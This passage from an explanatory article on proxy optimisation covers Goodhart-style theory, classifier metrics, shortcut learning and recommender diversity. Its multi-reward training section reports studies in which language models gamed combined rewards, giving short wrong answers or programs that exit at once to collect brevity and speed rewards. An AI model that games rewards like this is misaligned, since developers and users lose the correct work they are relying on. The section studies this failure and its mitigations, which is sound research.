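| Best for the goal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the score from 6 to 10 can bring the designers closer to their goal, since revenue and engagement quality were low at the start. Raising it further to 14.1 leaves them worse off than if they had never optimised.

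Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result depends on a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or pushes the goal below any given level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He considers two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. The goal is x + y, the score is x alone, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximising the score gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the goal ends at 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but a rise from 4 if it starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish harmful optimisation from beneficial optimisation.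 It also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy for such a goal can still do damage.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every state that is best for the goal keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the score then misses the best outcome, which in his example has a goal value of 6.64. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the score is then worse than doing nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each meets this stronger condition, but the one that starts with 2 of each does not.

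These conditions are easier to apply than compactness, partly because Actual Balance already assumes most of the conclusion. For anyone who accepts that a feed with no diversity would be worse than today's, the theorem adds only that the optimiser will produce such a feed. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins, so an optimiser that stops early may do only good.

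Ranking existing items is also less harmful than the process in the model, which can move resources around freely. If diversity is unrelated to the score among the available posts, choosing the top scorers keeps diversity near its average. Diversity falls only if high-scoring posts tend to have less of it.

### Training on several rewards at once

AI training optimises a score much more strongly than a jury does, because it adjusts the model thousands of times towards outputs with a higher reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how such strong optimisation can lead a model to systematically exploit small flaws in a proxy. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when the reward keeps rising but results get worse.

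Researchers often study over-optimisation cheaply by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this set-up. An ensemble combines several reward models that estimate the same preferences. According to *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but correlated errors can persist, which is the same limit that kept the four judges at 0.78.

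Many developers now add up rewards for different things. The argument for averaging doesn't cover this, because a reward for brevity is not a noisy measurement of correctness. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) published an early study of such combinations, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real person's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose at first and then fell.

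Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best stopping point for the two rewards together differed from the points for each reward separately. Limits based on the joint point also gave better results, so a developer can't work out a safe level for each component in isolation. But the study isn't evidence that over-optimisation is common, because the researchers built their evaluation score from six measures of word overlap and variety, which they chose so that Goodhart's law would hold.

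Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The model received up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, it switched to short, neatly formatted wrong answers, and its average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while its accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

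When the rewards had fixed weights, the model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it. When the weights shifted during training towards whichever reward was lagging, accuracy reached 60.7%. However, the average of the accuracy, format and length scores was higher with fixed weights (75.4) than with shifting weights (66.8), so a developer who compared the two models by that average would have chosen the one that was much worse at mathematics.

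Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested whether smaller weights on the extra rewards would prevent this. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with a reward for correctness and one other reward. In one experiment, the other reward went to answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In another, it went to negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so this reward imitates a flaw in a grading program. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

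| Training | Brevity reward, 1.7B model | Brevity reward, 4B model | Negative-answer reward, 1.7B model | Negative-answer reward, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Correctness 0.9, other reward 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up guessing, in answers of about nine tokens, even though correct answers under 200 tokens exist. When Li and colleagues gave credit for brevity only to correct answers, the larger model solved 58.1% of the problems, with answers 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Equal weights also failed in programming, where the smaller model was given an extra reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds. It learned to write programs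 that exit at once and solved none of the test problems.

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model of two strategies. In their example, guessing always earns the brevity reward and is right 10% of the time, while working the problem out is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. With equal weights, guessing earns 1.10 on average and working it out earns 1.01. They prove that an idealised version of the training then ends in guessing, even if the model starts out mostly solving the problems. If the developer actually values correctness nine times as much as brevity, a sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would put the strategies in the right order, with guessing at 0.19 and working it out at 0.83. The fault here therefore lies less in adding the rewards than in weighting them equally.

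Those weights still failed in three of the four experiments, probably because of how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and four of them are brief. The brief answers earn 0.1 and the others 0. After scaling, these rewards become +1 and −1, exactly as they would if brevity had a weight of 0.5. On problems the model can't yet solve, a smaller weight therefore doesn't weaken the incentive to be brief. For the smaller model and the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed the collapse. Training also collapsed under a variant of GRPO without the division, but their main experiments tried it only with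 equal weights.

This happened without heavy-tailed errors, since every reward in these experiments was either 0 or 1. Bounded rewards remove the danger Kwa and colleagues describe, but a model can still learn whichever reward is easiest to obtain.

Li and colleagues designed their extra rewards to be easy to earn, and their largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often commercial training runs fail this way. Fixed weights can also work. When Yuan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B with equal weights on correctness, format and length, its average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. In a task that required answers with citations, equal weights raised the citation score from 48.4 to 63.7 and slightly raised average correctness.

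## How the choice of metric moves a classifier's decision boundary

Critics who say that a single score gives a classifier a narrow decision boundary may mean that the classifier accepts too small a region of inputs, like a screening program that flags only the most obvious tumours. They may also mean that it relies on too few features, like a program that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of the tumours. These faults can occur separately, since a program that flags every image from one scanner relies on a single feature but may accept far too many images. The choice of metric largely determines how much a classifier accepts, but it explains much less about which features the classifier uses.

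### Accuracy, F1 and the threshold

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that a model has learned nothing useful, so it gives every patient a 0.1 probability of having it. Labelling every patient healthy gives an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0. Labelling every patient diseased gives an accuracy of 0.10 and an F1 of 2 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18. Tuning the model's threshold for accuracy therefore results in no patients being labelled diseased, while tuning it for F1 results in all of them being labelled diseased. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that labelling every case positive maximises the expected F1 of any uninformative model, however rare the positive class is.

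They also prove a rule for models that have learned something. It requires *calibrated* probabilities, which means, for example, that 30% of the items with a probability of 0.3 really belong to the class. The threshold that maximises F1 is then half the highest F1 that the model can reach. To see why, write A for the number of items in the class and C for the number that the classifier accepts, so that F1 = 2TP / (A + C). Accepting one more item, with probability p, raises the expected number of true positives by p and raises C by 1. F1 therefore goes up if

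2(TP + p) / (A + C + 1) > 2TP / (A + C),

which simplifies to p > TP / (A + C), or half the current F1. The best policy is to accept items in order of probability and stop when the next one falls below that level.

Labelling an item positive raises expected accuracy whenever its probability is above 0.5. The threshold for F1 is F1 / 2, which can't exceed 0.5, so moving a calibrated model from accuracy to F1 either lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a best threshold of half the precision for the product of precision and recall, so that threshold can't exceed 0.5 either. A threshold above 0.5 requires a metric that favours precision. For Fβ, the calculation above gives a threshold of Fβ / (1 + β²), which can be as high as 0.8 when β = 0.5.

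In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The model gives one group of 100 patients a probability of 0.6, another group of 100 a probability of 0.4, and everyone else a probability of 0.

| Metric | Score if only the 0.6 group is accepted | Score if both groups are accepted | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F0.5 (favours precision) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
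| F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| F2 (favours recall) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Accepting the second group finds 40 more ill patients but causes 60 more false alarms. This raises F1 and F2 and lowers accuracy and F0.5.

Using a threshold of t means counting one missed patient as much as (1 − t)/t false alarms. Tuning for F1 makes that ratio 2 in this example. If the model were so poor that its best F1 was 0.2, the threshold would be 0.1 and the ratio would be 9. Tuning for F1 therefore tolerates more false alarms per patient found as the model gets worse, although the harm of a missed diagnosis doesn't depend on the quality of the model.

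Whether a classifier should accept an item to maximise F1 also depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If it is the most probable item in the batch, accepting it maximises F1. If the batch is large and every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the classifier should reject the 0.1 item.

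Lipton and colleagues built a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They set the thresholds to maximise macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the individual tags. The model had almost no useful information about some rare tags, including "Platypus", for which the best threshold was about 0.0002. The system attached several such tags to more than a third of the test articles. The average concealed the problem because these tags would have had an F1 near 0 at any threshold. They did not see this problem when they maximised micro F1 instead, which pools the decisions about all tags before computing a single F1.

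Tuning for F1 can also make a classifier's threshold too strict by chance. If positives are very rare, a single positive that happens to rank at the top can give a higher F1 on the tuning data than accepting everything would. Lipton and colleagues simulated an uninformative model and chose its threshold using a million examples. As they made the positive class rarer, the chosen threshold went from accepting almost everything to accepting almost nothing, even though accepting everything had the highest expected F1 throughout.

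### Training for a metric or a mixture of metrics

Moving the threshold changes how many items a classifier accepts but not the order in which it ranks them. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a model ranks items by their true probabilities, some threshold on that ranking gives the best possible F-measure. Many models are too simple to rank items that well, and their best boundary may differ in shape as well as position from the one that ordinary training produces.

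Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, show this with classifiers that can only draw a straight line. In their simulated example, the best line for F0.5 is not even parallel to the line from a standard classifier, so no change of threshold can turn one into the other. Their method, METRO, trains the model for the metric itself. It uses the fact that F1 is at least λ exactly when

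2TP − λ(2TP + FP + FN) ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the left-hand side is a weighted sum of correct and incorrect decisions. Ordinary training can optimise this sum once a smooth approximation replaces the counts. METRO trains models with a range of values for λ and keeps the one that scores best on the metric. Earlier guarantees for such methods held only with unlimited data and no restriction on the type of model. Mao and colleagues prove upper bounds on METRO's shortfall for a given type of model and a finite amount of data.

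Mao and colleagues tested METRO on pairs of classes from three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, F1 was 0.900 after ordinary training, 0.904 after threshold tuning and 0.936 with METRO. On the other two collections, METRO raised F1 by only 0.014 and 0.004 over ordinary training. They have yet to test it on strongly imbalanced data, where the choice of metric should matter most.

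A designer who can't choose between metrics may want to combine them. In *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, Tu, Fan and Wu (2026) argue that different metrics often rank models differently, so a model that does well on several is a safer choice. They work with decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple questions, and give a formula for finding the tree that maximises a weighted sum of accuracy and an F-score, minus a penalty for the tree's size.

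For a calibrated model, a mixture of accuracy and F1 puts the threshold between the two metrics' own thresholds, so the classifier won't accept fewer cases than it would under accuracy alone. In the example with 1,000 patients, an equal mixture scores 0.76 if the classifier accepts only the first group and 0.78 if it accepts both. Accepting only the first group scores higher only if F1's weight is below about 0.23. Adding the second group raises F1 by 0.067 and lowers accuracy by only 0.02, so F1 has more influence than its weight suggests, as is typical when the class is rare.

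Tu and colleagues compared single metrics rather than mixtures of metrics. Across 18 datasets, training trees for F1 instead of accuracy raised average F1 on new data from 0.717 to 0.760 and lowered average accuracy only from 0.808 to 0.805. On a dataset about yeast proteins, the two trees had almost the same accuracy (0.709 and 0.704), but the accuracy-trained tree missed nearly all the positives and had an F1 of 0.085, compared with 0.563 for the F1-trained tree.

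The opposite happened on a German credit dataset, where the F1-trained tree had an F1 of 0.851 but its decisions had zero correlation with the truth. A tree that accepts everybody gets these results when 74% of cases are positive. Tu and colleagues also trained trees for this correlation, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes correct rejections into account. These trees had the highest average accuracy (0.811) and nearly the highest average F1 (0.753), but on the credit data they did worse than the accuracy-trained trees on all three measures.

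### Separate thresholds and explicit costs

If a classifier accepts too little or too much, the simplest remedy is to train it to estimate probabilities and then choose the threshold separately. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested this on an artificial dataset called "Galaxy", in which positives are rare. Tuning the threshold raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, the highest value possible on that data. However, the remedy depends on a model that already ranks the items well. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, reached no more than 56.5% even with tuning.

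Tuning the threshold for F1 still leaves the exchange rate between errors to the formula. A designer can instead state the cost of each error type and minimise

c₁ × (missed cases) + c₂ × (false alarms).

For a calibrated model, the best threshold is c₂ / (c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is the harm from a missed case and c₂ is the harm from a false alarm. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, regardless of how good the model is or what else is in the batch. This assumes that people don't change their features to get across the threshold.

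Training can also use costs, by making one kind of error count for more than the other. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, an earlier method that combined such costs with a tuned threshold reached an F1 of 0.919, against 0.904 for threshold tuning alone. Explicit costs seem preferable to F1 wherever somebody can defend even a rough ratio between the costs of the two errors. Otherwise, reporting precision and recall separately at least leaves the choice of ratio open.

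### Relying on too few features

Changing the threshold cannot repair a classifier that has learned the wrong features. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but has no lasting connection with the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower on similar images.

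Accuracy rewarded the shortcut in that case, but so would F1 or any mixture of metrics computed on the same images, so the fault lay mostly in the data. A common test for such problems is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained model correctly classified only 57.3% of the pictures in its worst group (one combination of bird type and background).

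Two conditions on the data help to explain when a shortcut wins. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with one genuine feature and one shortcut. The shortcut dominates if

(strength of shortcut) × (2α − 1) > (strength of genuine feature),

where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the right answer. If α is 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the genuine feature. If α is 0.5, it can't win at any strength.

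The amount of training data also affects which rule a classifier learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the exceptions to it. A complex rule gives a shorter description than a shortcut only if it saves more bits on exceptions than it adds in length. If it takes 1,000 more bits to write down but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives the shorter description once there are more than 10,000 examples. In the paper's experiments, neural networks moved from shortcuts to complex features as the data grew, in the order that this theory predicts. If the shortcut has no exceptions in the data, though, adding more data of the same kind does not favour the complex rule.

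### When the training method is at fault

Standard training also tends to find simple rules even when complicated ones predict equally well, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images in two halves. One class had a handwritten 0 joined to a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 joined to a photograph of a truck. Four well-known types of image network classified these perfectly using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their predictions, even though a network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate.

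Those networks could score perfectly from the digit alone, so using the photographs would not have raised their accuracy. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made artificial data with one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and many complex features that could each give 100%. Even after a search over training settings, the networks relied entirely on the simple feature and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. Using the complex features would have raised accuracy on new data, so the reason the networks ignored them must lie in how they learned, not in the metric.

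*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found a similar pattern in real images, where the shortcuts were less predictive than the genuine features but more readily available to the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, suggests that the bias is less fixed than the 2020 results implied. It returned to the images that joined digits and photographs, treated the networks' top-ranked components as their most important features, and found that the networks could generally take the photographs into account.

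*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two algorithms for adjusting a network's parameters, the standard SGD and the newer Muon, on digits with a misleading extra pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at once. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that training on smaller batches of examples, which makes each adjustment noisier, also reduced reliance on shortcuts. In all these comparisons, changing the training altered which features the network used, while the metric stayed the same.

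The features that networks prefer also vary between fields. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture and colour cues one at a time and found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape. Many researchers had believed that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Modern training methods and designs substantially reduced the dependence on local shape. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A preference for simple rules can help a network to generalise, so it is not always a defect. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that its value depends on the type of image task.

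### When equal scores hide different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they scored 19.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

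A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, scored much higher on the pixelated photographs, at 55.5%. Its copies' scores still varied about eight times as much on those photographs as on the ordinary ones. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in ten copies of a model that detects eye disease. The copies' results differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test.

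A developer who picks the copy with the best ordinary score is therefore choosing almost at random when it comes to performance on pixelated images or new cameras. Adding F1, precision or any other summary of the same test would not help much. The developer needs a component that measures that performance directly, such as a test on images from the new camera.

### Training and reporting by worst group

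Average accuracy is itself a composite score, because it adds up the accuracy on each group of cases, weighted by the group's size. Suppose 95% of bird pictures have the usual background, and a model gets 97% of those right but only 57% of the others. Its average accuracy is 95%. A gain of one point on the large group would offset a loss of 19 points on the small one. Optimising average accuracy therefore contributes to shortcuts that fail on small groups, because those failures lower the score very little.

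Worst-group accuracy measures accuracy on whichever group does worst, however small that group is. The Group DRO method trains a model to reduce its error on the worst group instead of its average error. Another method, deep feature reweighting, refits only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. It can work when the network has learned the genuine features but gives them too little weight. Both methods need a group label for each example, which few real datasets have.

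Kumar's method does not use group labels. After training, it makes the same small alteration to every input and checks which predictions change. A model classifies typical examples by a shared rule, such as the background, but has to fit the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for the exceptions are more fragile. Kumar used the examples with fragile predictions to rebalance the training data for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available.

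Results are less dependable when data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods on small image datasets with strong shortcuts and very few exceptions, as a hospital might have. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds altered images to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting generally did worse than methods that, like this one, use explanations of the model's decisions. An automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

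Delzer and Bender also found that the validation set contained too few exceptions to choose reliably between models. If the smallest group has 20 examples, a single example changes its accuracy by 5 percentage points, so a worst-group figure means little without the group's size.

Reporting by group is useful even when the training data are balanced. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that gaps can arise without any obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the model to learn. But a gap in one trained model may be partly luck. When D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model for skin conditions, the copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain the extra variation for most skin types, but for one, with 798 test images, the variation seemed to reflect real differences between the copies. To find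 out whether a training process is fair to a group, a developer therefore has to test several copies of the model on enough examples from that group.

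## Why ranking by one score makes results more alike

Most rankings, like average accuracy, treat each item separately. A list's variety depends on how its items relate to each other, and an item's own score contains no information about the other items.

### Scoring items one at a time

Rajendran (2026), in *The Steering Budget*, distinguishes decomposable metrics from non-decomposable ones. The paper is about programs that generate images and crystal structures, but the distinction applies equally to rankings. A metric is *decomposable* if it is an average of values that each output earns alone:

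Φ = (φ(D₁) + φ(D₂) + … + φ(Dₙ)) / n.

The average predicted click rate of a list is decomposable, meaning that it can be calculated by scoring each item separately. Diversity can't be calculated this way because it depends on how the items differ from one another. If one item is replaced with a copy of another, diversity should fall, a requirement that *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) calls uniqueness. But a decomposable metric rises whenever the copied item has a higher value than the one it replaces. Rajendran argues that this mismatch also helps explain why generative models become repetitive when developers tune them one output at a time.

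Suppose a user of a video site wants topic A with probability 0.7 and topic B with probability 0.3. Each video on the wanted topic satisfies the user with probability 0.5, and a video on the other topic never does. An A video then has a 0.35 chance of satisfying the user and a B video has a 0.15 chance, so a system that ranks videos by this chance fills a list of ten with A videos.

| List | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
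|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| 9 A and 1 B | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| 7 A and 3 B | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| 6 A and 4 B | 2.7 | 0.97 |

Ten A videos give the most expected hits, but none for a user who wants B. Replacing one with a B video lowers expected hits by 0.2 and halves the chance of a visit with no hits. Six A videos and four B videos give the best chance of at least one hit.

A designer can't get that list by adjusting the item scores. If every B video receives a bonus of less than 0.20, the list remains all A, and if the bonus is larger, the list becomes all B. The same jump between extremes occurred when a weighted sum was used to choose among three recommendation models. It happens here because each item's score is fixed, while each further A video adds less to the chance of a hit than the one before. The first adds 0.35, the second adds 0.175 and the third adds 0.0875, which is less than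 the 0.15 that a first B video would add.

Real lists are often more mixed, because a topic runs out of strong items. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, describes a user of a Netflix-style service who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. He estimates from public film data that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so the tenth romance film still outranks the top action film, and the top ten is all romance. An action film would make the top ten if romance were less than about 68% of the user's viewing history.

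### Why accuracy and diversity seem to conflict

Many researchers treat accuracy and diversity as rival objectives. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, trace part of the conflict to how researchers measure accuracy. Standard metrics count every hit on the list, as though the user would consume all of them. But someone who watches one film in an evening benefits only from the best recommendation. The table's two columns correspond to these two views, and the preference for ten A videos comes from counting hits the user has no time to watch.

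Peng and colleagues prove that the best long list gives all topics equal shares if the user needs only one hit and every item on the wanted topic has the same chance of being one. In the video example, the best list of any length has one or two more A videos than B videos, even though the user wants A more than twice as often as B.

The answer changes if some hits are better than others. For several common distributions of value, Peng and colleagues show that a topic's share of the best long list is proportional to pᵞ, where p is the chance that the user wants the topic. The exponent γ depends on how likely exceptionally good items are. For p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, the shares are:

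| Value of an item on the wanted topic | γ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss, with equal chances | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 2 | 84% | 16% |

If value follows a power law, the next A video may be far better than all the previous ones, so adding more is worthwhile. If value has an upper limit, a few A videos usually include one close to it.

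The best mix also depends on hit rates. If each B video satisfies 20% of the people who want B, while each A video satisfies 50% of those who want A, then B should take about 76% of a very long list. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give more space to ice cream than to milk. More shoppers want milk, but almost any milk will do, whereas people are particular about ice cream.

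These results mostly concern long lists and users who want exactly one topic at a time, and they don't account for any pleasure people take in variety itself. But they do explain why diversifying can serve users better while losing the platform clicks, a benefit the platform will miss if it judges the change by total clicks.

### Training on what the system showed

A recommender that retrains on its own results can make this narrowing worse through what researchers call a *feedback loop*. The system shows the items with the highest predictions, users respond mostly to what they see, and the next version of the model learns from those responses. It gets little new information about items the system didn't show, so a prediction that was too low is unlikely to be corrected.

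Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated such loops in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, with 100 users, whose tastes never changed, and ten new items at every step. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the items the two consumed overlapped, compared with the overlap under perfect recommendations.

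When the recommenders trained only once, this overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, every method except random recommendation kept increasing the overlap without a matching gain for users. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbour's. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to account for what the system had shown users reduced the overlap and raised the benefit.

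Results from newer simulations are more mixed. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. They simulated two years of behaviour under eight recommenders, each retrained monthly, and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the concentration of demand from 0.71 when users ignored its recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them, on a scale from 0 (all items sell equally) to 1 (one item gets all the sales). A simpler method, which recommends items similar to past purchases, changed concentration only modestly. On the Last.fm data, every recommender had mild effects.

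Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each user's own consumption became less diverse over the two years, which they attribute to the feedback loop. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because diversity declined in a similar way however often users followed recommendations, and those who followed them more often had more diverse consumption throughout. The cause may be how the simulation models choices made without recommendations, since it draws 40% of the options for those choices from things the user has bought or played before.

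A field experiment shows more directly that a feedback loop can keep a recommender system from learning what users like. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a randomly chosen group of users a boosted share of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase continued for weeks after the boost ended.

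Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content to them. They infer this from changes in exposure and response rates and can't observe it directly, but it would explain why the effect outlasted the campaign. It also suggests that a platform needs to show some items with low predictions occasionally, if only to test whether the predictions are right.

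### When better recommendations spread attention

Evidence from Netflix suggests that optimising recommendations does not always make viewing more alike. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment with 8.56 million subscribers that ran for 60 days from February 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the period. Netflix optimises the system for signals such as plays and ratings, which it treats as proxies for whether people will keep subscribing. None of the changes aimed to promote less popular titles.

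With the improved system, a standard measure of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Attention moved from the most popular 5% of titles to the next 45%, and the least popular half hardly gained. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%.

Aridor and colleagues think that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little information about who would enjoy the others. A better model can match a moderately popular title to its audience with less data. If they are right, better predictions would remove some of the sameness in recommendations, but not all of it, since the all-A list in the video example comes from predictions that are exactly right.

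The experiment has limits. Every author worked at Netflix, 60 days is a short time for a feedback loop to develop, and both groups had a mature recommender. Viewing across all subscribers can also become less concentrated while each person's own list stays uniform, although the rise in the number of different titles played is some evidence that this did not happen.

Estimates from a model of Netflix viewers' choices agree with the experiment. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), ranking titles by popularity would cut engagement by 12% compared with the current system, and matrix factorisation, an older recommendation method, would cut it by 4%. Both would make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and add almost no diversity.

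A system that is not yet on the Pareto front can improve accuracy and diversity at the same time. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) reported gains in both on three datasets by combining a method that favours accuracy with one that favours novelty.

### Copying whatever ranks highest

Rankings can also reduce variety by changing what people produce. In *Don't follow the leader*, Livan (2019) simulated 200 people who repeatedly chose among 1,000 activities, as researchers choose fields or video makers choose formats. Each person's earnings depended on the activity's potential and their skill at it. Low earners were likely to switch, either to the activity of someone ranked above them or to a random one.

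When 10% of switches between activities were imitation, the leaders' choices showed no pattern. When 90% were, the top ten soon settled on the same activity, and early luck decided which one everybody copied. Total earnings were higher with more imitation because people found the activities with high potential sooner. But earnings became less equal, the bottom tenth eventually did worse, and the ranking reflected skill less well.

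In Livan's model, an activity gives the same reward no matter how many people choose it. On a real feed, the hundredth copy of a successful video would probably attract less attention than the first, which would give producers a reason to stop copying. The simulation shows that a ranking can cause convergence, but it can't show how strong the effect is on any actual platform.

### Re-ranking the whole list

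Because the problem comes from scoring items separately, most remedies keep the item scores and add a second step that chooses each new item based partly on what is already on the list.

The oldest well-known method is *maximal marginal relevance*, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, developed for search engines. It puts the most relevant item first, then repeatedly adds the remaining item with the highest value of

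λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to any item already chosen).

This is still a weighted sum, but one of its components changes as the list grows. With λ = 1, the method ranks by relevance alone, and lower values of λ penalise repetition more.

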